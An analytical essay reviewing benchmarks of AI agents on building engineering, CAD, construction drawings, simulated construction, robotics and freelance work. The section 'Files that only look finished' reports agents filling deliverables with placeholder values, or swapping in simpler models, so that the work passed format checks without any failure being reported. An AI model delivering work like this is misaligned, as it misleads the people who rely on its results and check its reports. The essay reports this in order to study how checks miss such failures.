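The success rates, 79% for agents and 100% for engineers, are even less comparable. Jiang and colleagues accepted a project only if the engineer's work passed, so the engineers could not score below 100%. Each project also had only one engineer, so nobody knows how another engineer would have done with the same request.

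The agents' times leave out writing the request, which took the engineers a median of 65 minutes. Even with that time added, the agents were much faster. But the engineers wrote these requests after finishing the projects, when they already knew what a good result looked like, and the figures don't include time for checking the agents' work.

Most of the eight projects consist of simulation and data analysis, and none involves designing a whole building. The results therefore support the narrower claim that agents can do many of a building engineer's calculations once someone has defined them exactly. The Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance work, does include architecture and product-design jobs.

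### What a structured request changes

The version of the request affected the results far more than the choice of model. On the seven projects that had both versions, the structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75 and the success rate from 5% to 76%. It improved the result in 93 of 125 matched pairs of runs and worsened it in 12.

An AI grader attributed 101 of the 120 failures on original requests to unclear requirements. In most of these, the agent had done reasonable engineering but delivered it in a form the scoring program could not check. One agent, for example, produced a single file instead of seven daily ones. On the weather project, all nine Claude runs retrieved the correct data but failed because the request had not specified that the files needed coordinate columns.

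A human client would probably have accepted some of this work, or asked for a fix in a short email. Part of the rise from 5% to 76% therefore reflects file formats that the agents could not have guessed, just as some SWE-bench tasks required a function name that wasn't in the issue.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to using agents for this work is how people specify it, not what the agents can do. But finding out what a client wants is also part of an engineer's job, so a generalist would need to ask questions, which these agents had no way to do.

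The language model that prepared the structured requests did ask questions, and it checked whether each request made seven points clear: the goal, the input data, the software, the settings needed to reproduce the result, the files to deliver, the method of evaluation, and the rules for trying again. Four of the eight original requests made the goal clear, and none made any of the other six points clear, although seven of the eight came from people who described themselves as builders of AI agents.

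The model asked 361 questions, about 45 per project, and needed a median of 16 rounds to complete a request. This is some evidence that current systems can help with the requirements stage if the harness requires them to. However, 30% of the questions concerned the scoring rules, which matter more in a test than in work for a client. The engineers could also answer from a finished project, while a client planning a new building may not have decided on the answers yet.

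### When expert advice lowers the score

Adding the engineer's advice to a structured request lowered the average score from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. It helped in 40 matched pairs and hurt in 59.

The heat-pump project shows how advice can limit an agent. The engineer's method for modelling the pump scored 94.4. In 15 of the 18 runs that received this method, the agent followed it step by step and got exactly the same score. In eleven other runs, the agent compared its model's errors at each outdoor temperature and found that the pump works differently in cold weather. The engineer's method did not account for this, and those eleven runs scored between 99.5 and 100.

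In another project, the agents had to choose between models of a building's heat flow. The advice led them towards more complicated models and heavier testing, and successful runs fell from 12 to 6 out of 18. Jiang and colleagues suggest that engineers describe what to achieve and what to check, and leave the method open.

This finding is tentative because it rests on only eight projects, but it counts against a simple version of the tool view, in which an agent does best when a person plans every step. The plans that helped Peng and colleagues' agents in large software systems came from solutions that already worked, and they named files that the agents often missed. The heat-pump agents, however, could find a better method without help.

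### Files that only look finished

In Buildrix, a configuration mistake left the GPT models without internet access on the weather project, so they could not download any data. Nine runs filled the required files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and earned 50 points each.

Similarly, on a project that required EnergyPlus, a standard program for simulating energy use in buildings, the GPT agents replaced the simulation with simpler models of their own. In eight runs on the structured request, they delivered the results of these simpler models, with a placeholder in place of the simulation model file. The Claude agents searched the computer, found an installed copy of EnergyPlus, and scored 100 every time.

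Jiang and colleagues say the affected runs need to be repeated with the correct set-up, so they are poor evidence that Claude is the better engineer. The runs are more useful for showing how easily a check can miss this kind of failure, since an engineer who opened one of the weather files would see the right columns filled with numbers. A reported error would have done less harm, because the engineer would have known to restore the connection.

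A harness can require evidence before it accepts that work is complete. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tests agents that design mechanical parts, using software that measures the part the agent has made. If the agent declares a new version finished before seeing its measurements, the harness rejects the declaration and tells the agent to review them first. This would expose a diameter that differs from the specification, but not an error in the specification itself.

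### Reading construction drawings

Mankodiya and colleagues tested whether agents can find mistakes in construction documents. Experts inserted errors, such as a reference to the wrong detail, into drawings from real public projects. The test has 196 tasks of nine types. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Code. Each model had one attempt per task.

The agents also did the tasks with extra tools from Nomic, a company that sells document software and employs three of the paper's four authors. These tools extract the text, layout and references from drawings. The table shows the four models' average score out of 100.

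| Task | Standard harness | With Nomic's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the list of sheets with their titles | 81 | 82 |
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 75 | 94 |
| Find references that lead nowhere | 75 | 72 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 71 | 71 |
| Check that a detail's title matches the drawing | 63 | 62 |
| Answer technical questions about a detail | 46 | 79 |
| Find conflicts between specifications and drawings | 39 | 59 |
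| Check that a note describes the element it points to | 25 | 29 |
| Check a contractor's submitted documents against the requirements | 13 | 19 |

Coding agents did well where they could search a drawing set for text, as they would a folder of code. In 77% of the runs, they used a program that extracts text from PDF files. This works for comparing titles, but it loses the position of the words and the lines between them.

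The effect is clearest in the notes. Agents scored 100% on the two tasks where the text alone revealed the error, but 5% on the ten where they had to follow a line from a note to part of the drawing. The gap is too wide for the small number of tasks to explain. Lack of access to images doesn't explain it either. Codex agents converted pages into images in 96% of their runs, compared with 32% for Claude agents, but did no better on the visual tasks.

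Nomic's tools helped most when the agent had to find the right information. There were only 12 tasks that involved finding drawings, so the 19-point gain on them is about two more correct answers per model. Nomic benefits from these gains, but the results are more credible because they also include tasks where its tools made no difference or hurt performance.

The agents scored lowest on checking a contractor's documents, with or without the tools. They flagged many things that were not problems. A reviewer has to judge which departures from the specification matter, and that judgment is partly subjective.

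A program calculates the scores, mostly by looking for particular words or structured answers, although Mankodiya and colleagues write that professional engineers or architects grade the results. Professionals helped create the test, but the scores do not show whether they would have accepted the agents' reports.

### Changing a building model

Many design teams also keep a detailed digital model of a building, a practice known as building information modelling (BIM). Besides the shape of a window, for example, the model stores its type, its material and the wall it belongs to, so an agent that moves the window must also move the opening in the wall.

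*BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 edits of this kind and scored each result on geometry, types and properties, and relations between elements. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best overall average, 49.5%. It scored 69% on geometry, 42% on types and properties, and 38% on relations, so an edit can look right on screen even if, for example, a door isn't linked to any wall.

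No model fully solved more than 3.4% of the tasks, where solving one meant scoring at least 98% on all three measures. That figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which achieved it, passed the geometry check on 37.3% of tasks, the check on types and properties on 25.9%, and the check on relations on 27.8%. If passing one check had nothing to do with passing another, it would pass all three on

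0.373 × 0.259 × 0.278 ≈ 2.7%

of the tasks. The actual figure is barely higher, which is odd, since an easy edit should be easy on all three. The scoring may be partly responsible. Each task has only one reference solution, and Nithyanantham and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative can lose points.

The harness was also basic, with one tool and at most 20 calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all its calls on 46% of the tasks. The scores are a baseline for models from the first half of 2026, not a limit on what a professional product could do.

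Surprisingly, most AI models scored about as well on realistic houses with some 600 elements as on small scenes with about 20, probably because they could search the building model with code. Adding a new element was the hardest type of edit. The agent had to give it a shape, a type and a position, and connect it correctly to its surroundings.

*BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a related test by several of the same researchers. The best score on 100 building-model tasks was 50.2%, and some correct results came from faulty reasoning.

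### Designing mechanical parts

Mechanical engineers usually work with parametric computer-aided design (CAD), in which named dimensions control a shape. If an engineer changes the diameter of a hole, the software rebuilds the part.

In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) of the company gNucleus AI tested 13 combinations of AI model and harness on 100 such parts. The agents used FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and had to produce a CAD model that had the right shape and that an engineer could edit.

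The score combines two values between 0 and 1. The first, *g*, compares the part's volume, surface and other geometric properties with a reference. The second, *s*, measures how many of the specified dimensions are correct. For a part with at least ten dimensions, of which *f* are wrong or missing, the formulas are

s = max(0, 1 − f/10)

score = 2gs / (g + s)

In one task, the part is a flat plate with triangular openings and 86 specified dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code got 74 of them right but scored zero, because *s* is zero whenever there are more than ten errors. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 86 right and scored 0.999. On another part, a connector for a joint, Fable 5.1 got every dimension right but scored only 0.419, because its geometry score was 0.265.

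These rules are harsh, but a manufactured plate with 12 wrong dimensions will probably not fit. The rules can also be unfair, because two identical shapes can get different geometry scores if the agents built them from different features. A dimension also counts as missing if the checking program cannot find it in the model.

| Type of task | Best average score | Model and harness |
|---|---|---|
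| Reproduce a part from an engineering drawing | 84.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code |
| Create a part from a written description | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code |
| Create a part from a description, then change it | 44.4% | GPT-6 Astra, Codex |
| All 100 tasks | 61.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code |

The newest models have improved most on drawings. In the same harness, Opus 5.5 scored 22 points higher than Opus 5 on drawings but only 1 to 3 points higher on the other tasks. The early-2026 results on construction drawings may therefore understate what current agents can read. But a drawing of one part is much easier to read than a construction sheet, because every line and number on it belongs to the same object.

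The harness affects how well a model can use a drawing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31% on drawings in one harness and 17% in another.

The systems were least reliable at creating a part and then changing it. Across all 13 combinations, 42% of attempts at these tasks scored zero, and every attempt at five of the tasks scored zero. Engineers routinely change designs, so this weakness matters more than the average score suggests. Coding agents had similar trouble extending their own programs.

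GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9% overall, close to the best score, at about $3.18 and 14 minutes per part. At that price, an engineer can afford to discard many failed attempts, as long as the failures are quick to recognise.

### Parts that look right

A part can have the right shape and still behave badly when someone changes its dimensions. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gives the example of a part with a cone, a flange and a ring of bolt holes. The AI model's program tied the base of the cone and the ring of holes to the radius of the flange. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the correct design. An engineer who checked only the original size would have missed this.

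In a test of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,030 of 2,400 programs produced a valid solid, but 58% of those broke at least one stated requirement or basic manufacturing rule. The models did much better when they edited a supplied design. They made the requested change without damaging the rest in 59% to 72% of cases, although those changes were smaller than the ones in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*.

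Singh and colleagues also used finite element analysis, which divides a part into many small pieces to calculate how it bends and where stress builds up. Generated parts agreed closely enough with the reference in only about a third of the cases where the two could be compared. The solver failed in just 5 of 1,809 attempts, so a completed simulation was almost no evidence that the design was right.

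Joining parts was harder still. The models' first choice of which surfaces or edges to join on two bodies was correct 56% of the time, but they got the whole connection right, including how it moves, only 11.5% of the time.

These models are older, and each had a single attempt without tools, so a current agent that can measure its own work should do better. There is a similar gap between working code and the right shape for industrial parts. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used parts from factory equipment. Across six leading models and four types of input, 57% to 81% of the programs ran, but the overlap between the generated solid and the real one (their shared volume divided by their combined volume) was only 0.28 to 0.54.

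### Designs that a simulator can check

Some engineering problems have many good answers, and a simulator can test any of them. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) collects 101 such problems from nine fields, including structures, robotics and electronic circuits. In one, the AI model designs a controller to keep a tank of liquid at the right temperature, and a simulation shows whether the controller reacts quickly enough and remains stable.

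The best model, OpenAI's o3, met all the requirements in 34% of its attempts. It scored 24% on mechanical systems and 31% on structures, and no model solved any of the analog circuit tasks. These models are well over a year old, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline.

On 71 of the tasks, Guo and colleagues gave the model its simulation results and asked it to improve the design. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of them, but the feedback did not help with the analog circuits.

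For three of the models, wrong arithmetic accounted for at most 9% of errors. Missing engineering knowledge and violated constraints were much more common. A calculator or simulator can remove arithmetic errors, but the model still has to identify which constraints matter.

Agents can also run professional analysis software. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) presents a multi-agent system that turns a description of a building frame into input for three programs that structural engineers use. The system's average accuracy on 20 problems was between 98% and 100%, but its developers ran the test, and the problems were probably small compared with real projects. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that realistic structures often take hundreds or thousands of modelling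 steps, while existing agents usually handle only a few.

In those tests, the description supplies the loads, whereas the agent in *MechFoundry* (2026) starts from the name of an object, such as a piece of furniture or a landmark. The agent decides how people use the object, what holds it in place, what it is made of and which forces act on it, then calculates the effect of those forces. It completed 50 objects in 5 hours 23 minutes, for about $65.

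Choosing the loads is an engineering decision, so an agent that does it well is more than a calculation tool. But the graders were other language models, three Claude Fable 5.1 agents and three GPT-6 Astra agents. If the agent assumes too little weight on a chair, a reviewer with similar training may make the same assumption.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes longer work on a single part, apparently a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open. Before each simulation, the agent had to predict the results and explain why. In one run it made 38 tool calls, including 16 programs, 14 checks and six rounds of simulation, and nobody had to prompt it to continue. This is real iteration towards a goal, but people had already supplied the simulation and the design code, with its set of adjustable dimensions. They also asked the agent to list any changes it would have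 made if these tools had allowed them.

### Who approves the result

The legal accountability that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind already exists for many buildings, because a licensed professional has to approve the structural design. That person may face legal consequences if the building fails, even if someone else or an AI system made the drawings.

An agent's usefulness to that professional depends on how much work the approval takes. Suppose a project normally takes an engineer 40 hours. If she spends one hour writing the request and four hours checking the result, the agent saves her 35 hours. If she has to repeat the calculations before she can trust any file, it may save her almost no time.

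Programs score the main tests of design work (Buildrix, AEC-Bench, BIM-Edit and *Parametric CAD Bench v3*), and none of these tests reports how long a licensed engineer would need before approving an agent's design. Chen and colleagues say that their checks do not certify a part for manufacture.

Physical tests of agents' designs still seem to be rare. *RoboBuilder* (2026) comes close. Its agents design robots from toy-like bricks and receive real-world video as feedback. An agent that has failed a level may design one custom part for a 3D printer. Software checks the part and produces the file for printing, and the physical robot provides the next check. A plastic part costs little to replace, so the agent can try a design that might break, which would be unacceptable for a beam in an occupied building.

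## Building in simulated worlds and on real sites

A design file shows every part already in place, but a builder has to add the parts one at a time, and the structure must stand at every stage. An arch, for example, needs temporary support until its last stone is in, so a correct drawing of the finished arch doesn't show how to build it.

Simulations let researchers test AI agents on building tasks cheaply, because a collapse wastes no materials and a program can check the result. But they leave out weather, worn tools and uneven ground, so an agent that succeeds in a simulation has done only the easier part of building.

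### Factories in Factorio

In the video game Factorio, players mine ore, smelt it, and lay out machines and conveyor belts that make increasingly complicated products. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns the game into a test for language models, which play it by writing programs. The agent either gets fixed resources and a production target ("lab-play") or builds the largest factory it can ("open-play").

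One target on the *Factorio Learning Environment* website is to make 16 iron gears per minute. Working out how much iron this takes is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to place the drills, furnaces and assembly machines on a map so that each can supply the next.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in early 2025, completing 7 of the 24 lab-play tasks. In open-play, the models discovered useful improvements such as electric drills, but they failed to automate more complex products such as electronic circuits. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the failures to weak spatial reasoning and poor error analysis. They presented a version with 33 lab-play tasks at NeurIPS later that year. All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

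### Bridges and roofs in Minecraft

Most blocks in the game Minecraft stay where a player puts them, even in mid-air, so an agent can finish a building that could not stand in the real world. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing engineering rules and includes 723 test tasks, such as building foundations, domes, arch bridges and wheelchair-accessible houses.

Programs check each structure's material, shape and size, and on some tasks the order of construction. To find floating blocks, a program starts from the blocks on the ground and moves to every block that shares a face with one it has already reached. Any block it never reaches is floating.

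On some tasks, Lee and colleagues also calculate the stress in the structure:

stability score = min(1, σ_ref / σ_max)

Here σ_max is the highest stress in the agent's structure and σ_ref is the highest stress in a good human design. In one task, the agent had to build a flat roof on exactly five columns, arranged to be as stable as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used five columns but put the fifth against one of the others instead of in the centre. The stress peaked at about 140 megapascals, compared with about 60 for a balanced layout, which gives a score of 0.43.

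Newer models often make this kind of mistake too. GPT-5 mini used the right materials on 90% of the tasks that specified them, but got the shape right on only 38% of the tasks with a shape requirement. Its structures also failed the check for floating blocks about a third of the time. It still had the best overall result, meeting every pass-or-fail requirement on 39.6% of the tasks, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two professional construction engineers who had played Minecraft before solved about 90% of a 25-task sample.

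Some of this gap comes from the test conditions. The agents received no images, so they never saw what they had built. Their standing instructions also told them to be very brief. When Lee and colleagues removed that instruction, four models scored 20 to 40 points higher on building in a workable order, although some of their other scores fell.

The instructions also forbade questions, so the models could not ask what the client meant by a "five-bed house". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each built a house with five beds in it, while a human participant understood that the client wanted five bedrooms.

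The models did better than the two engineers on a task that a formula can solve, which was to build the largest possible one-room cabin from 56 planks. The best answer is a 4×4×4 cube with a 2×2×2 hollow inside, which uses exactly 56 planks (4³ − 2³ = 56). The models often found it, but neither engineer did.

The test doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 62.3% for shape on the 25-task sample, barely more than Sonnet 4.5's 60.5%.

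### Balancing two cubes on one

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 51 target structures to build with blocks. The agents have to direct a simulated robot arm, and blocks can fall, whereas Minecraft agents can place a block instantly. The language models receive a written table of block positions and can use commands such as "pick and place". The current version covers models up to early 2026.

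One task is to build a T from three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. Suppose each cube is 1 unit wide. The centre of each upper cube is then 0.5 units from the middle of the base, exactly above its edge, so the slightest error tips the cube off. The solution is to turn the base by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach

√2 / 2 ≈ 0.71

units from the middle, and the centre of each upper cube rests safely inside the base.

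Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts at this task and kept notes between them. On the first attempt, it tried three times to put the same cube in the same place and failed each time. By the third attempt, it was holding one upper cube in place with the gripper, and it concluded that two correct cubes out of three was the maximum. In its notes, it mentioned "wedging, angling" as a possible solution but called it unlikely.

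Agents that kept notes in this way solved over 90% of the 23 easy tasks, which mostly require placing blocks one after another, but almost none of the 27 hard ones. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, solved two of the hard tasks. One hard task is to build a leaning tower of seven blocks. The agent must prop up the overhanging blocks, add counterweights, and then remove the props once the tower can support itself.

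Ghugare and colleagues found that the agents rarely tried something just to see what would happen. In Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, they suggest that this lack of exploration is the main obstacle. The type of feedback may also matter, since a fallen cube, unlike a compiler error, doesn't show what to change.

The test was small, with one run per model on each task and at most three attempts per run. The agents could see only their last few steps in full. An agent with more attempts and images of the blocks might discover the rotated base.

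### LEGO models with a checking program

The strongest evidence on late-2026 models comes from *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave eleven agents 300 written descriptions, such as a pelican riding a bicycle, and asked for designs made of real LEGO parts. A third of the tasks allow up to 400 parts, and another third require 400 to 4,000. For the rest, the agent can use only the 783 pieces of one retail set, as a builder might have to work with what is already on the site.

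A design is valid if it keeps to these limits, has no overlapping parts, and stays still in a simulation of gravity. The agents had tools to search for parts, join them at their connectors, view the result, and run a program that checks the design and identifies the parts at fault.

Five of the eleven agents produced a valid design for every description. Kulits and colleagues then took the tools away from two of them, leaving only the parts library and a guide to the file format.

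| | GPT-6 Astra, with tools | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-5.6 Luna, with tools | GPT-5.6 Luna, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid designs | 100% | 40% | 100% | under 1% |
| Average number of overlaps | 0 | 7 | 0 | 156 |
| Average number of disconnected pieces | 2 | 6 | 5 | 83 |
| Described features present | 95% | 94% | 79% | 81% |

Without the tools, both models still produced designs that looked like the description, but most were physically impossible. The AI judge rated the appearance of Luna's designs even higher than when it had the tools. The spatial mistakes in Factorio and Minecraft may therefore be easy to correct once a program detects them. However, the agents lost the checking program and the tools for joining parts at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much the checking program contributed.

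BrickBench also makes building easier than it is in reality. Its simulation treats connected parts as one rigid body, so a heavy arm hanging from a single stud passes even if the real one would snap off. It checks only the finished design, and the agent never has to find a workable assembly order. Agents in BuilderBench had to plan the order of assembly and mostly failed on the hard tasks, though they used older models.

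People could still usually tell the agents' work from human work. Five raters familiar with LEGO design compared agents' models with human models that had similar numbers of parts, and correctly picked the human one in 323 of 360 pairs. They mistook Astra's model for the human one in 4 of 21 pairs, a higher rate than for any other agent. Kulits and colleagues say the agents' models lack the proportions, surface detail and clever use of parts that human designers achieve. But the two models in each pair showed different subjects, so raters may sometimes have recognized the agent's model by its unusual subject.

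### Finding a way through Portal

In the puzzle game Portal, the player crosses a series of rooms by opening pairs of linked holes in walls, floors and ceilings. The game requires planning in three dimensions, though it doesn't involve construction. In September 2026, a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play the full game. The model finished it without a walkthrough or scripted help, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*.

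The model received screenshots and the player's coordinates, and the game paused while the model chose its next action. tbreak reports that the run lasted almost 24 hours, including about two hours of play, and took 3,336 tool calls. That is an average of 26 seconds per call, including about two seconds of play. The calls would have cost $571 at OpenAI's standard prices, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* says the hobbyist's $200 subscription covered them.

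This is a single run that the hobbyist publicised himself, so it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed. Portal came out in 2007 and its solutions are widely available online, so Astra may have learned some of them in training. The pauses also removed any need to react quickly, whereas a robot on a building site would have to respond to a falling beam in real time.

### A language model programs a robot dog

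Success with one kind of physical AI is weak evidence about other kinds, though people sometimes treat the following three as one. A language model can plan a robot's work or write its control program, a trained policy can guide a robot's hands, and a construction machine can automate a single job, such as digging.

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. According to *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025), the team that could use the language model Claude took about half as long as the team that could not. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

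Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

- 361 minutes for the team without Claude
- 181 minutes for the team with Claude
- 9 minutes 35 seconds for Opus 4.7, averaged over three trials

These tasks included connecting to the camera and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. Opus 4.7 also wrote a program to detect the ball, which only one of the human teams had managed. A researcher plugged in the laptop, wrote the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Nobody corrected the code, but people had already divided the project into steps.

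Opus 4.7 failed at the last step, which was to bring the ball back. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People steering the robot by hand brought the ball back by watching it and adjusting after each nudge. The human teams failed to write a program that did the same, although a more experienced colleague succeeded. Ilie and colleagues think that current Claude models could probably do it with more time and a better harness.

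The twentyfold speed advantage is over beginners, so the lead over a robotics engineer would probably be smaller. The tasks Opus 4.7 finished are mostly software integration, on a robot that its manufacturer had already taught to walk. The result therefore shows that coding agents can also work on robots' software, but it provides little evidence about whether they can build anything physical.

### A robot that folds laundry

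In robotics, a *policy* is a program that turns sensor readings into movements. Developers can train one on recordings of a task instead of writing rules for each movement. Import AI describes how the start-up Sunday built a policy called ACT-2 by training a large general model, then improving it with a small amount of data from its own robots. The robots folded 778 garments of nine types with a success rate of 99.1%, which implies about seven failures. Blouses were harder to fold than T-shirts, but the success rate for them was still above 90%.

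The figures come from Sunday itself, and people chose the job and collected the training data. ACT-2 can handle a crumpled sleeve without instructions, which older industrial robots could not do, but folding laundry needs little planning.

A failed fold also does no damage to the next garment, while a badly laid brick affects every brick above it. If a robot laid each brick with 99.1% reliability and nobody corrected its mistakes, it would lay 100 bricks without a fault

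0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40%

of the time, and 1,000 almost never. To build a wall, it would have to notice a bad brick and lay it again, which is the same kind of correction that Opus 4.7 could not make with the ball.

### Machines for one job, and whole buildings

A machine can dig a trench to a preset depth, or lay bricks from a digital plan of a wall, without a language model or dexterous hands. Engineers design each such machine around one job. A bricklaying machine may run for hours without an operator, but it is still a tool in this debate because people designed the wall, ordered the bricks and decided where the machine should stand. Laying a record number of bricks per hour would be evidence of good engineering, but it wouldn't show whether an AI system can plan a building.

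None of these studies tests such a machine on a building site or documents an AI system taking a physical structure from brief to completion. BrickBench comes closest to covering the brief and the design, but nobody had to assemble the results. RoboBuilder's agents got as far as physical toy robots.

A strict definition of "end to end" would also rule out an AI system that designed a footbridge, ordered the steel and directed a human crew, because people would do the physical work. That seems too strict as a test of planning, since architects don't do the physical work either. A fairer test would count how often the crew had to correct the plan.

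## Whether the same systems do other professional work

An agent that finishes software projects alone may still be unable to do other professional work, such as drawing a floor plan. The tests of construction drawings, machine parts and LEGO models don't show whether one system can do many kinds of work, because each used different models, harnesses and standards. Several other tests use one rule to judge the same system's work across many occupations.

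### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly as freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include work in product design, architecture, games, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

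The agent receives the brief and the input files, and has to deliver finished work. A reviewer compares the result with the freelancer's and chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A client would accept it, and it is better overall than the freelancer's.

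Three people review each result, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Across all agents, reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and in another submission a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

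The rate has risen quickly since then. The July scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the top of the ranking.

| Model or agent | Ranking | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
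| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise up to July came from better conditions. At the launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. Because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, the Center for AI Safety also added a second agent, which criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. If the conditions have stayed the same since July, most of the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 must come from the model.

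With 240 projects, the standard error on a rate of 41.3% is about 3 points, so Fable 5.2's lead is not due to chance. Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart. The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months. That cannot continue for long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

The rankings give each model a single rate, so they don't show which kinds of work account for the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists audio work, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval as the main successes. That list dates from the launch, when successes were very rare.

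There are also reasons to be careful about the reviews. Mazeika and colleagues report that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all the work is bad. Two reviewers who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. Reviewers also spent an average of 11.4 minutes per submission. That is plenty for a logo but may be too short to find a wrong formula in a data analysis. Outsiders can't check much of this, since 230 of the 240 projects are private, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

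### Work that experts prefer

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and an expert needs about seven hours for each. Another expert compares the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is how often the grader prefers the AI's work, sometimes with ties included.

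In a test OpenAI published in autumn 2025, GPT-4o won or tied against experts 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best models at the time of publication were approaching the experts' quality. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of professionals in software development, but not in every kind of work. Yet in October 2025, GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects.

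More recent scores come from a version of the test that Artificial Analysis (2026) runs. It ranks models on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the probability that its work wins a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, which means Sol's work would win against Astra's about 56% of the time. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped too early, as many agents did in ProgramBench. Astra did better than Sol on two other tests of office work. It scored 69% to Sol's 60% on business workflows, and on a test of professional documents it met every criterion in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.

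### Partial credit and full passes

More than 250 industry experts helped create *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which has over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work. According to *AgentTime* (2026), a checking program scores each result from 0 to 1, and only a 1 counts as a full pass. In June 2026, the average full pass rate in the hardest tier was below 1%. That average covers many combinations of model and harness, so the best one may have done considerably better. The average also predates Astra and Opus 5.5.

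*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses 67 of the easier tasks, reports two scores for the same work. If sᵢ is the result on task *i* and there are *N* tasks, the formulas are

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on each of ten tasks, while another scores 1 on three and 0 on the rest. The first has a partial score of 90 and a binary score of 0, while the second scores 30 on both. As with near misses in software, the first agent is more useful to someone who can correct small mistakes. Someone who can't is better served by the second, as long as they can tell which three results are correct.

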